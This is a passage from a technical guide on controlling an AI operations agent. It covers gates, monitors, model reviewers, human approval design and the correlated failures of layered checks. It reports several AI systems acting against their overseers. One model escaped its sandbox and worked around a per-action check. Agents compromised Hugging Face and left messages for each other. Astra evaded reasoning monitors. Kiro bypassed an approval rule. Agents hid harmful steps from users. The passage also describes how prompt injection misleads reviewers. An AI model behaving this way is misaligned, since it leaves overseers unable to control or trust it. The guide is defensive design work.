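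*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that such a guarantee holds only for what the system tracks, and the tracking may have gaps. In CaMeL, for instance, a value can keep its trusted label even though an untrusted condition determined it.

For the operations agent, the hardest part would be labelling the tickets. A ticket contains the agent's assignment but may also contain text from strangers. Labelling the whole ticket untrusted would prevent the planning model from reading its assignment, while labelling it all trusted would let planted instructions through. The ticket system would have to separate the employee's request from any customer comments and label each by its author.

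### One database command under three policies

The company still needs a policy for the command that deletes old session records. The agent makes 50 bulk deletions a month, one of which would also delete orders. Suppose four of the 49 harmless ones also remove rows from a second table, for example when the agent clears abandoned shopping baskets and the items in them.

| Policy | The harmful deletion | The 49 harmless deletions |
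|---|---|---|
| Too broad: allow any deletion with a date filter | Runs | All run |
| Too narrow: refuse every deletion | Stopped | All stopped |
| Adequate: allow a deletion if only the table it names loses rows | Held for a person | 45 run and 4 wait for a person |

The broad policy allows the harmful command because its date filter is sensible. The narrow policy prevents the harm, but it blocks 49 useful jobs a month and gives engineers a reason to lend the agent an administrator's account.

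The third policy needs some support from the other controls. The agent's account should be able to delete only from tables of temporary data. Otherwise a command that named the orders table would pass, since only that table would lose rows. The policy would also pass a command in which the agent wrote June instead of January, because that mistake deletes too many sessions but affects no other table. A daily limit and a 30-day copy of the deleted rows would help in that case.

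If the four basket deletions turn out to be routine, the company can add basket items to the rows that such a command may remove. It shouldn't add orders just because people keep approving the requests.

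## Monitoring the model and its actions

A check that compares the command with the ticket could detect that the agent wrote June instead of January, an error the policy for bulk deletions would miss. Such a check is usually a language model, so it will also make mistakes. The company has to decide what the check should read and whether it should return its result before or after the command runs.

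### What a monitor can watch

| What to watch | What it reveals | What it leaves out | Dependence on the watched model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Planted instructions, before the model acts on them | Whether the model will follow them | None |
| Internal activations | Patterns linked to known kinds of misbehaviour | Anything nobody has trained the monitor to recognise | Complete |
| Written reasoning | Purposes, plans and doubts | Whatever the model works out without writing it down | High |
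| Each proposed action | The exact command and its target | Purpose and side effects | Low |
| The whole sequence of actions | Harm that builds up from acceptable steps | Events outside the recorded sequence | Low |
| State of the outside system | Damage, whatever caused it | The cause, and harm that nobody measures, such as copied data | None |

The last column becomes important when the provider replaces the model. If the new version writes down less of its reasoning, a reasoning monitor has less evidence, although the agent can do just as much damage. A monitor that counts orders works as before. Monitoring actions is nearly as robust, because the command that the monitor reads is also the command that runs. (A command that starts a script can still leave the details in a file that the monitor hasn't read.)

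A scan of the input can detect an attack before the agent acts, but the protection also depends on how the system handles the text it flags. In Claude Code, the scanner adds a warning to the prompt and still passes the suspect text to the model, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The protection therefore depends partly on how the model responds, even though the model is what the attacker is trying to hijack. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a stricter design for Chrome's agent, in which the scanner blocks actions based on content it classifies as an attack.

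Activations are the numbers that a model computes between reading its prompt and writing its output. An activation probe is a small classifier that someone trains to recognise a pattern in them, for example by comparing cases where the model followed a planted instruction with cases where it didn't. Probes are cheap to run because the model has already computed the numbers, and they might pick up something the model never writes down. But a new model may have different patterns, so someone has to test the probe again and perhaps retrain it. A company that rents its model from a provider usually has no access to the activations at all. (Anthropic calls its input scanner a probe but doesn't say whether it reads activations.)

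Monitoring the outside system requires no access to the agent, but the alarm often comes late. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents first ran commands on the site's servers on July 11. On July 19, eight days later, OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm over unusual use of credentials, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

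### Why safety training isn't a second check

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, stay within their instructions and ignore planted ones. This can greatly reduce how many harmful actions an agent proposes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of planted-instruction attacks that its models resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell from about 1 in 27 to 1 in 476. OpenAI used the same automated approach to generate attacks for training and testing, so unfamiliar attacks may succeed more often. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

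Training isn't an independent check, because the same parameters that produce a harmful command would have to reject it. Even a model trained to be cautious has no basis for refusing to clear old sessions if it has no information about the database's deletion rule.

A company also can't simply multiply the benefit of training by the benefit of a gate. Suppose the operations agent proposes ten harmful calls a month, and a gate catches the nine that are obviously dangerous but misses the tenth. A better-trained model might stop proposing five of the obvious ones. The agent would then propose half as many harmful calls, but the same one would still get past the gate each month. The unchanged gate's miss rate would rise from 10% to 20%.

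The effect of training also depends on the control layer around the model. After the July attack, OpenAI built a test of how often its models tried to compromise infrastructure, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with ChatGPT's production control layer and standing instructions. A company that changes either the control layer or the instructions should therefore measure the rate again. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes alignment, meaning the model's own tendency to behave as intended, as the "primary lever" and monitoring as an additional layer. That priority is reasonable for a developer, but a company that only uses the model can add checks more easily than it can retrain the model.

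### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor, usually another language model, can read these steps for signs of a bad plan and may give a warning before the model issues a harmful command. It can also help distinguish a mistake from a deliberate breach when both would lead to the same command.

The July attack provides some of the best evidence for this method. OpenAI's reasoning monitors weren't running on the evaluations involved, but OpenAI later concluded that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, and over a week before the alarm about credentials. However, OpenAI had used hindsight to improve the monitors in its investigation, so the result is weaker evidence than catching a new kind of incident would be. OpenAI now requires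 reasoning monitors for all tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluations with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The method depends on models continuing to write down what matters. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. It meant that the reasoning contained less incriminating information when the model misbehaved, according to a system card passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that monitorability declined at most output lengths. When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors.

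OpenAI says its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests of that kind, and that Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor to violate security restrictions. It also found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. Reasoning monitors are therefore still worth running, but a company can't assume that a monitor that worked on the last model will work as well on the next.

Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes data through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more computation between written words. Several safety researchers are more worried about later models. They told Fortune (2026) that other companies might take the technique further, until humans can't read a model's reasoning at all.

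The operations company may not be able to run a reasoning monitor itself, since providers often withhold the model's full reasoning. OpenAI monitors all tool-using work that outside customers do with Astra, but a provider's monitor won't have the information that deleting sessions from the company's database also deletes orders.

### Three reviewers of proposed actions

Three developers have published designs for model judges used as gates, which decide whether an agent's action should run. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the one in OpenAI's Codex, and OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* gives its settings. Claude Code's is called auto mode, and Chrome's is called the User Alignment Critic.

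| | OpenAI's Auto-review | Anthropic's auto mode | Google's User Alignment Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions it reviews | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or the permitted tools | Most actions except reading, editing files in the project, and commands the user has allowed | Each browser action that the agent proposes |
| What it receives | User's messages, agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and results, the exact request | User's messages and the agent's tool calls | User's goal and metadata about the action |
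| What it doesn't receive | Agent's hidden reasoning | Agent's messages and reasoning, and tool results | Unfiltered web content |
| When refusals pile up | Stops the turn after 3 in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews | Turns to a person after 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | Agent can return control to the user |

Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the reviewer's input so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. It removes tool results because planted instructions usually arrive in them. In its tests, adding both back made the reviewer worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

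This design assumes that the user's messages are trustworthy. If the operations company passed whole tickets to the agent as user messages, the reviewer would give a stranger's comment in a ticket the same authority as an employee's message. The ticket system would still need to separate strangers' comments from employees' messages, as it would for data tracking.

OpenAI's reviewer receives more evidence. For instance, if the agent had looked up the database's deletion rule, the reviewer could infer from the result that orders were at risk. But text planted in a tool result can also reach the reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands.

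Chrome's Critic has the least to read and the simplest task, deciding whether an action serves the user's goal. Google built it with Gemini, the same model family as the agent, so it is less independent of the agent than its separate position suggests.

None of these reviewers would automatically receive the number of orders a deletion would remove. OpenAI's reviewer can look up information with read-only commands but rarely does. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), its reviewer now receives the current state of the code repository before a command that could discard unsaved work. It also receives a report of whether an upload's destination is public, private or trusted.

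### Published error rates

Anthropic's reviewer works in two stages. A quick filter answers yes or no without written reasoning and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model examines the action again with written reasoning and can allow it.

| | Harmless calls stopped (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
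| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Overeager actions are attempts to help in which the agent does more than the user authorised. The later stage can only release actions that the filter flagged, so it reduces false alarms but adds misses. If these rates applied to the operations agent, the filter alone would interrupt about 1,700 harmless calls a month. Adding the later stage would reduce that to about 80, but about one more harmful call would get through each month. OpenAI made a similar choice for a code-review tool. It accepted that the tool would find somewhat fewer faults, because developers bypass tools that raise too many false alarms.

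The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite its history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions to fix this, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

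Results on other tests vary widely. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, a miss rate of 11%. On synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the reviewer more context. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions across 128 ambiguous situations. Many of those actions were edits to project files, which auto mode never sends to the reviewer. That exemption would be a serious gap for the operations company, because its deployment system installs whatever the agent writes.

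OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions and 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections aimed at running code, stealing secrets or uploading data. When Trębacz and colleagues included prompt injections aimed at deleting or altering data, the miss rate for prompt injections rose to 9.8%. They say the reviewer mostly allowed the additional cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. The reviewer also rejected about 0.9% of sampled requests that users had approved. Parker gives no error rates for Chrome's Critic.

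Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from Trajectory Labs, a testing company, which tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. The reviewer therefore seems to have let through about 31% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, far more than the 0.7% in OpenAI's own test. The two tests used different attacks, and Anthropic had an interest in the outcome. OpenAI had also released a newer version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the result. But the gap could also appear if some harmful actions never crossed the boundary where the reviewer checks them.

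The same comparison provides little evidence of how well Anthropic's reviewer works, because the models resisted almost every attack on their own. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, or about two attempts in 2,160 if each model faced the full set.

### Harm that builds up over several actions

A reviewer that considers one action at a time can approve every step of a harmful sequence. Chu identifies this as a feature of attacks on agents, where authorised actions can combine to cause harm. For example, the operations agent might read customer records for one ticket, save them in a shared file, and attach the file to a reply on another ticket, with an ordinary explanation for each step.

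OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes similar trouble with an internal model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI asked it to work on a public benchmark and post the results only to the messaging service Slack. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results on the public site GitHub, and the model followed those instead. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one spent an hour finding a way out. In another task, it found a way around a check that examined actions one at a time.

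OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reads the whole session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses low in severity. OpenAI gives no detection rate, and the replayed sessions didn't always repeat the original misbehaviour.

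One of those misses was a command to kill every process the agent had permission to kill. The command timed out before it could run. "Low severity" accurately describes what happened, but a company evaluating its monitor should grade a miss by what the action would have done.

Someone also has to decide which actions belong to one sequence, because harm can span several sessions. Before the July attack, OpenAI's agents in separate runs left messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. It would make sense for the operations company to group actions by account and the data they affect, as well as by session.

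When one agent delegates work to another, its request takes the place of the user's message, so the second agent's actions can all appear authorised. Anthropic therefore runs its reviewer when the work is delegated, while the reviewer can still compare the task with what the user asked for. The reviewer runs again when the results come back, because text that the second agent read while working may have hijacked it. This time the reviewer examines the second agent's full history, but it can only add a warning.

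### How much can happen before anyone responds

With a monitor, the agent keeps working until something stops it. In the meantime,

calls completed = calls per minute × (minutes until the alert + minutes from the alert until the agent stops).

Since the July attack, OpenAI has expected staff to pause the activity behind any alert of the highest severity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent making 20 calls a minute completes 600 in that time. If the monitor reads the logs only every ten minutes, the total could reach 800. Ten agents with the same fault could complete 6,000 calls even if the monitor reports it immediately.

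For the operations agent, 600 calls are 3% of a month's work. At its average rate of one harmful call in 2,000, they would include 0.3 harmful calls. The expected number is higher here, because an alert is a sign that the session is worse than most.

Whether the company can tolerate the delay depends on how fast the damage grows and whether anyone can undo it.

| Harm | After 30 minutes at 20 calls a minute | Suitable control |
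|---|---|---|
| Deleting linked orders, with no copy | The first call does all the damage | Gate |
| Sending customer records to a stranger | One reply is enough | Gate |
| Restarting the payment server at a busy time | One call interrupts sales | Gate |
| Crediting customers $20 by mistake | Up to 600 credits, or $12,000 | Daily limit and a monitor |
| Making faulty code edits | Up to 600 edits, but none reaches the website before deployment | Later review, with a gate at deployment |
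| Labelling tickets wrongly | Up to 600 labels to correct | Sampled review |

The company can also change a system to tolerate more delay. If the ticket system held each outgoing reply for 30 minutes, someone could cancel a bad one after an alert, though customers would wait longer for every answer.

Stopping the agent automatically is much faster than waiting for a person to do it. A monitor that takes six seconds to read a call and then pauses the session would let only about two more calls through. But false alarms would then interrupt the agent's work, sometimes halfway through a change. OpenAI says it is working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

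Putting a gate on every call would avoid these delays but slow everything else. At two seconds a call, it would add about 11 hours of waiting a month across the operations agent's 20,000 calls. OpenAI avoids most of this waiting by letting actions inside the sandbox run without review. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by its staff's agents, 720 went to the reviewer, which denied 7. If the same share of the operations agent's calls needed review, the gate would check 1,440 a month and add about 48 minutes of waiting.

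Sampled review can cover some of what the gates leave out. Suppose a careful reviewer reads a random 5% of each day's sessions on the following day. A fault that occurs in only one session has a 5% chance of being in the sample, so the reviewer will probably miss a one-off disaster, and would be too late to prevent it anyway. But a fault that occurs in 45 sessions has about a 90% chance of appearing in the sample at least once. Sampling therefore suits repeated faults that are easy to miss, such as an agent routinely opening customer records it doesn't need.

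The operations company could then put gates on bulk deletions, outgoing replies, deployments and restarts, and let the agent read files and run sandboxed tests without waiting. A sequence monitor would follow all of these actions. If it raised an alarm too minor to justify stopping the agent, the control layer could send every later call in that session through the gate until someone had reviewed the alarm. A false alarm would then delay each of those calls by two seconds instead of interrupting the job.

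## Deciding which actions a person must approve

When the gate at the database finds that a deletion would remove 4,000 orders, somebody has to decide whether the company wants that. A person may know things that no automated check has access to, such as what the orders are for. The right person also has the authority to accept a loss on the company's behalf and is accountable for the decision. A model judge can only estimate what the user would have allowed. But the advantages of human review disappear if the reviewer approves the request without examining it.

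### What weakens a review

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of looking for other evidence. Wang, Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who were supposed to check a system's recommendations came to accept them without scrutiny. The better the system performed, the less prepared people were to take over from it.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of oversight with a coding agent. Each of 36 participants completed six Python tasks, and in two of them the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks didn't detect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the error in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks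 where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, so time spent was a better sign of a real review than confidence.

A visible failure made participants more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the task came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These samples are too small to show how quickly attention fades.

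Approval fatigue is the loss of attention from answering many requests. Anthropic tested for it with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in a test environment without being told what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

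Anthropic's automatic reviewer let through 116 of the same commands, and the testers refused 6 of those. Adding the testers as a second check would have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%. Anthropic used the study to justify making automatic review the default. The testers had no systems of their own at risk, so engineers protecting their own company's database might do better.

In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure doesn't prove they are careless, because a perfect reviewer of the operations agent's calls would approve 1,999 out of 2,000. The 25% of interactive sessions that start with the prompts turned off are a clearer sign of fatigue. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. The experienced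 users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so some of them may be watching the work instead of approving each step.

Time pressure also helps determine how closely people examine an agent's work, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners.

A hurried reviewer is likely to read the agent's own summary, which may leave out the harm. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, in tasks where the harm emerged only partway through. In three sets of results, agents took the harmful step without telling the user in 76.7%, 50.3% and 14.5% of runs, and took it and told the user in at most 1.6%.

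### The reviewer's workload

Suppose the operations company has a person review every call that a model judge flags. In Yang's test, one judge wrongly flagged 16 of 379 harmless cases (4.2%) and missed 59 of 560 harmful ones (10.5%). At those rates, the judge would flag about 840 of the agent's 20,000 monthly calls by mistake, along with about nine of the ten harmful ones. At two minutes each, the reviews would take about 28 hours a month, and only about 1 flagged call in 95 would be harmful.

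The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, because harmless calls outnumber harmful ones by about 2,000 to 1. The table shows the same calculation for other judges.

| Judge | False-alarm rate | Harmless calls flagged | Harmful calls flagged | Hours of review | Real alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic's two-stage reviewer, on its own data | 0.4% | 80 | 8.3 | 3 | 1 in 11 |
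| Sonnet 5, in Yang's test | 1.1% | 211 | 8.3 | 7 | 1 in 26 |
| The judge above, in Yang's test | 4.2% | 844 | 8.9 | 28 | 1 in 95 |
| Sonnet 4.6, in Yang's test | 20.1% | 4,009 | 9.6 | 134 | 1 in 417 |

Yang's cases were written for testing, and some of the harmless ones are deliberately difficult, so ordinary calls may cause fewer false alarms. Anthropic's false-alarm rate comes from real calls by its own staff. In calculating miss rates, Yang also counts a judge's request for human review as a catch, which is reasonable only if someone does the review.

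Flagging a harmful call doesn't stop it unless the reviewer then refuses it:

harmful calls stopped = harmful calls × share flagged × share of those the reviewer refuses.

If the company's reviewer did no better than Anthropic's testers, the reviewer would stop about 1.2 of the ten harmful calls a month in the 28 hours. At the 5% refusal rate seen after many prompts, the reviewer would stop about one every two months. A judge that refused everything it flagged would stop nine a month, but it would also refuse 840 harmless calls. Anthropic makes this tolerable by returning each refusal to the agent with a reason, so the agent usually needs one retry after a false alarm.

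A person should therefore review a few requests chosen in advance. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and finds that escalating every action is not the safest policy. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) adds that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones matter. Both results depend on assumptions about how people tire.

### Choosing what to send

The value of asking a person about an action is roughly

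chance that it is harmful × loss that nobody can undo × share of harmful requests the reviewer would refuse.

The company should ask whether the loss a review is expected to prevent is more than the cost of the reviewer's time and the delay. Under the policy for bulk deletions described earlier, the gate holds five deletions a month, and one of them would destroy orders worth $20,000. If the reviewer can see the order count and would refuse nine out of ten such deletions, reviewing each request is worth 1/5 × $20,000 × 0.9, or $3,600. If the reviewer sees only the command, its date filter looks sensible and the reviewer would probably approve it, so the review is worth almost nothing, even though the deletion is just as severe and permanent. Reviewing a code edit with a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing $100 of repair work is worth at most five cents.

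The formula leaves out one cost, which is that every extra request reduces the attention available for the others. The company can keep the number down by applying these rules in order:

1. Refuse actions that nobody should approve during a session. Anthropic's reviewer, for instance, never approves sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants to do so has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally.
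2. Let the action run if someone can cheaply undo it before anyone relies on the result.
3. If it can't be undone but the possible loss is small, set a limit on the amount.
4. If it can't be undone and the possible loss is large, ask a person who can see the fact that decides the question.
5. If nobody can see that fact, obtain it first or refuse the action.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar sequence, in which a system applies its prohibitions first, then its permissions, and sends any remaining actions to a person. The paper sorts actions by reversibility and impact. The last two rules above add visibility as a criterion, because a reviewer who can't see the deciding fact can only guess.

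Irreversible actions may be rare enough for this to work. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, only 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls appeared irreversible. At that rate, the operations agent would make 160 such calls a month. However, Claude classified each call from that call alone, so it could easily misjudge a deletion with hidden side effects.

For the operations agent, the list of requests might look like this. The monthly numbers are invented.

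| Action that waits for a person | Requests a month | What decides the question | Who decides |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Deletion that also removes rows from a second table | 5 | Number of rows lost from each table | Owner of the affected data |
| Reply containing records about anyone except its recipient | 10 | Full text, attachments and recipient | Head of customer support |
| Deployment that changes payment or deletion code | 20 | The changed lines and independent test results | An engineer who didn't assign the task |
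| Restart of the payment server at a busy time | 15 | Current sales and the state of the backup server | Engineer on call |
| Request for wider access | 4 | The exact permission and its expiry date | Owner of the system |

Reviewing these 54 requests for ten minutes each would take nine hours a month, about a third of the time needed to spend two minutes on every alarm from the 4.2% judge. The drawback is that only the automatic checks guard against harm outside the five categories.

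### Approving an action, a plan or a rule

Approving each action lets the reviewer see exactly what will run. But a long task produces many requests, and each may look harmless by itself.

Alternatively, a person can approve a plan with fixed bounds. For the ticket about old session records, the plan might allow the agent until six o'clock that evening to delete up to 200,000 rows dated before January from the sessions table, as long as no other table loses rows. The gate has to enforce these bounds, because otherwise the agent could depart from the plan after getting approval. Enforcing the bound on other tables would stop the deletion that destroys the orders, even if the person who approved the plan didn't know about the database's deletion rule.

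People seem to examine plans more closely than single actions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of permission requests. Some of the plan rejections probably mean the user wanted a different approach, so the gap doesn't measure how well people detect danger. A plan also settles decisions before the agent has learned much about the task, so any step outside the plan's bounds should need a new approval.

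Standing rules go further by settling decisions before any task begins. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared them with other methods in a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 113 participants worked outside the software industry. Those who approved every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. Those who saw only the ten actions that a model had escalated, including all seven, blocked 53.9%, so reducing the prompts from 18 to 10 brought no visible improvement. (Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone.)

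The third group wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked about 20 percentage points less than the group that was asked to approve every action. Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions they were asked about. Some may have liked the agent's idea, since 88% of the group asked to approve every action allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. The comparison is also imperfect because Yan later recruited extra people only for the group with standing rules.

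A company shouldn't automatically turn repeated approvals into a standing permission. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating them as stable preferences, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that "always allow" settings silently widen what the system trusts.

### Requiring two people

Two-person approval suits the few actions that could threaten the whole company, such as deleting the live database or its backups. As with two gates, the second approval adds little if both reviewers tend to miss the same things. The company should therefore choose reviewers with different knowledge, such as the owner of the orders and a database engineer, and hide the first reviewer's decision until the second has decided.

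The agent must also be unable to bypass the rule. Amazon's Kiro agent bypassed an approval rule by using an engineer's permissions. The gate should therefore require approvals from two named people, given through accounts that the agent can't use, and no employee's account should be able to override it. Since each request takes two people's time, extending the rule to routine work would soon bring back the fatigue it is meant to reduce.

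### What to show the reviewer

Many approval prompts show only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. The command "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

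For a deletion, the reviewer needs the following, none of it supplied by the agent:

- the exact command, from the gate that will run it
- the number of rows it would remove from each table, from the database
- the original request, from the ticket system, with the author of each part
- whether a backup exists and how long a restoration would take, from the backup system
- the reason the gate stopped the command

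If the agent's explanation appears, it should come last and be labeled. The screen also shouldn't recommend an answer, since that encourages automation bias. Dissanayake and colleagues mention interventions that make people think about a problem before or while they receive an AI system's help. The company could ask the reviewer how many orders the deletion should remove before showing how many it would remove. Someone who enters zero and sees 4,000 is unlikely to approve the command by habit.

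An approval should apply only to the effect that the reviewer saw. For example, if the order count changes between the approval and the deletion, the gate should cancel the approval and ask again. *Approve What, Exactly?* tests designs that limit approvals in this way. With simulated approvers, these designs completed all 97 ordinary tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark and averaged 0.75 approval prompts per task.

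A refusal needs a defined scope as well. Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing between rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach. Otherwise, an agent refused permission to delete the sessions with one command might try to delete them with ten separate commands.

### When nobody answers

The gate should deny an action if no one responds to the approval request. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation describes this default for unattended runs in manual mode, where Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless someone has allowed it in advance. Approving automatically after a delay would remove the protection at night and on holidays, when people are also slowest to notice damage.

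For the session records, the gate can cancel the transaction, save the request and let the agent work on another ticket. When the reviewer returns, the gate should count the rows again before asking for approval. The agent should also request approval before it starts a task that would be unsafe to leave half finished.

Waiting for approval is sometimes riskier than acting without it. If the payment server stops responding at three in the morning, the company loses sales every minute until the server is restarted. The company could send the request to a second engineer if the first hasn't answered after five minutes. It could also approve one restart in advance, provided the server has processed no payments for ten minutes. If that restart doesn't work, the agent should wait for a person, because further restarts could interrupt a repair.

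## Measuring whether checks fail together

The operations company now has several checks to combine, including a rule layer, model judges from different vendors and a count of affected rows. To measure how often these checks fail together, someone has to run all of them on the same cases and count the misses they share. Testing each check alone can't show this. The company's logs can't either, because once one gate refuses a call, the next gate never receives it.

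### One rule layer and four model judges

Yang did this with 1,119 written agent actions. Of these, 560 were labeled as actions to block, 379 as actions to allow, and 180 as deserving only a warning. Yang left the warning group out of the error rates. The rule layer was the one with 174 patterns. The four judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three Anthropic models, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Each check could answer allow, warn, block or review, which passes the decision to a person. Until the discussion of escalations, the figures below count a review as a catch.

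Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions (10.5%), and the rule layer missed 75 (13.4%). Joint misses differed greatly between pairs of these checks.

| Harmful actions | Opus and the rule layer | Opus and Haiku |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both missed | 7 | 29 |
| Only Opus missed | 52 | 30 |
| Only the other check missed | 68 | 30 |
| Both caught | 433 | 471 |
| Joint misses expected if errors were independent | 7.9 | 6.2 |

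The rule layer missed 12% of the actions that Opus missed, close to its usual 13.4%. Haiku missed 49% of them, nearly five times its usual rate. Haiku is more accurate than the rule layer when each is tested alone, but Opus and Haiku together let through 5.2% of harmful actions, compared with 1.3% for Opus and the rule layer. At the operations agent's rate of ten harmful calls a month, this would mean about six serious incidents a year with Haiku and one or two with the rule layer.

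The rule layer and the judges also raised false alarms on mostly different actions. The rule layer wrongly flagged 17 of 246 harmless actions, and each of the four judges flagged at most one of those 17. Almost every false alarm from the rule layer would therefore be an extra interruption.

### Counting equivalent independent layers

Yang turns a joint miss rate into a number of equivalent independent layers. This is the number of gates with independent errors that would have the same joint miss rate, if each of them had the stack's average miss rate. The average here is the geometric mean, which for two gates is the square root of the product of their miss rates. If n independent gates each miss a share g, together they miss gⁿ. Solving for n gives

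equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the single miss rates).

For Opus and the rule layer, the geometric mean is √(0.105 × 0.134), or 0.119, and the joint miss rate is 7/560, or 0.0125:

ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) = −4.38 / −2.13 ≈ 2.06.

For Opus and Haiku, the geometric mean is 0.105 and the joint miss rate is 29/560, or 0.0518:

ln(0.0518) / ln(0.105) = −2.96 / −2.25 ≈ 1.32.

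So the second judge counted as about a third of an independent layer. A result above 2 means that fewer actions got past both checks than would be expected if the checks were independent, but here the difference is about one action.

The lowest possible result isn't always 1. If the better gate's misses all lie among the other gate's misses, the joint miss rate equals the better gate's miss rate, and the formula gives

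floor = ln(lowest single miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the single miss rates).

The floor is 1 for two equally good gates and 1.06 for Opus and the rule layer, but it can be much higher if one gate is poor. Yang also tested a crude blocklist of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of harmful actions. Pairing it with a judge that misses 10.5% would give a floor of 1.87, so the pair would appear to be worth almost two layers even if the blocklist caught nothing that the judge missed. Anyone who reports the number of equivalent layers should therefore include the floor or rescale the result so that 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence. On that scale, Opus and Haiku score 0.32, and Opus and the rule layer score 1.06.

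Across all ten pairs, two judges were equivalent to 1.21 to 1.57 independent layers, and a judge paired with the rule layer was equivalent to 1.80 to 2.13. These numbers measure how much the checks' failures overlap and are a poor measure of how many harmful actions get through. For example, two gates that each independently miss half of all harmful actions count as exactly two layers but still let a quarter through.

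A gate's own miss rate is also a poor guide to how much it adds to a stack of checks. Yang extended the rule layer with a pack of rules for cloud services, which lowered the layer's own miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%. But combining the extended version with any three of the judges caught nothing that the original version and the same judges had missed, because all four judges already caught every cloud action that the new rules caught.

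### How to count a request for review

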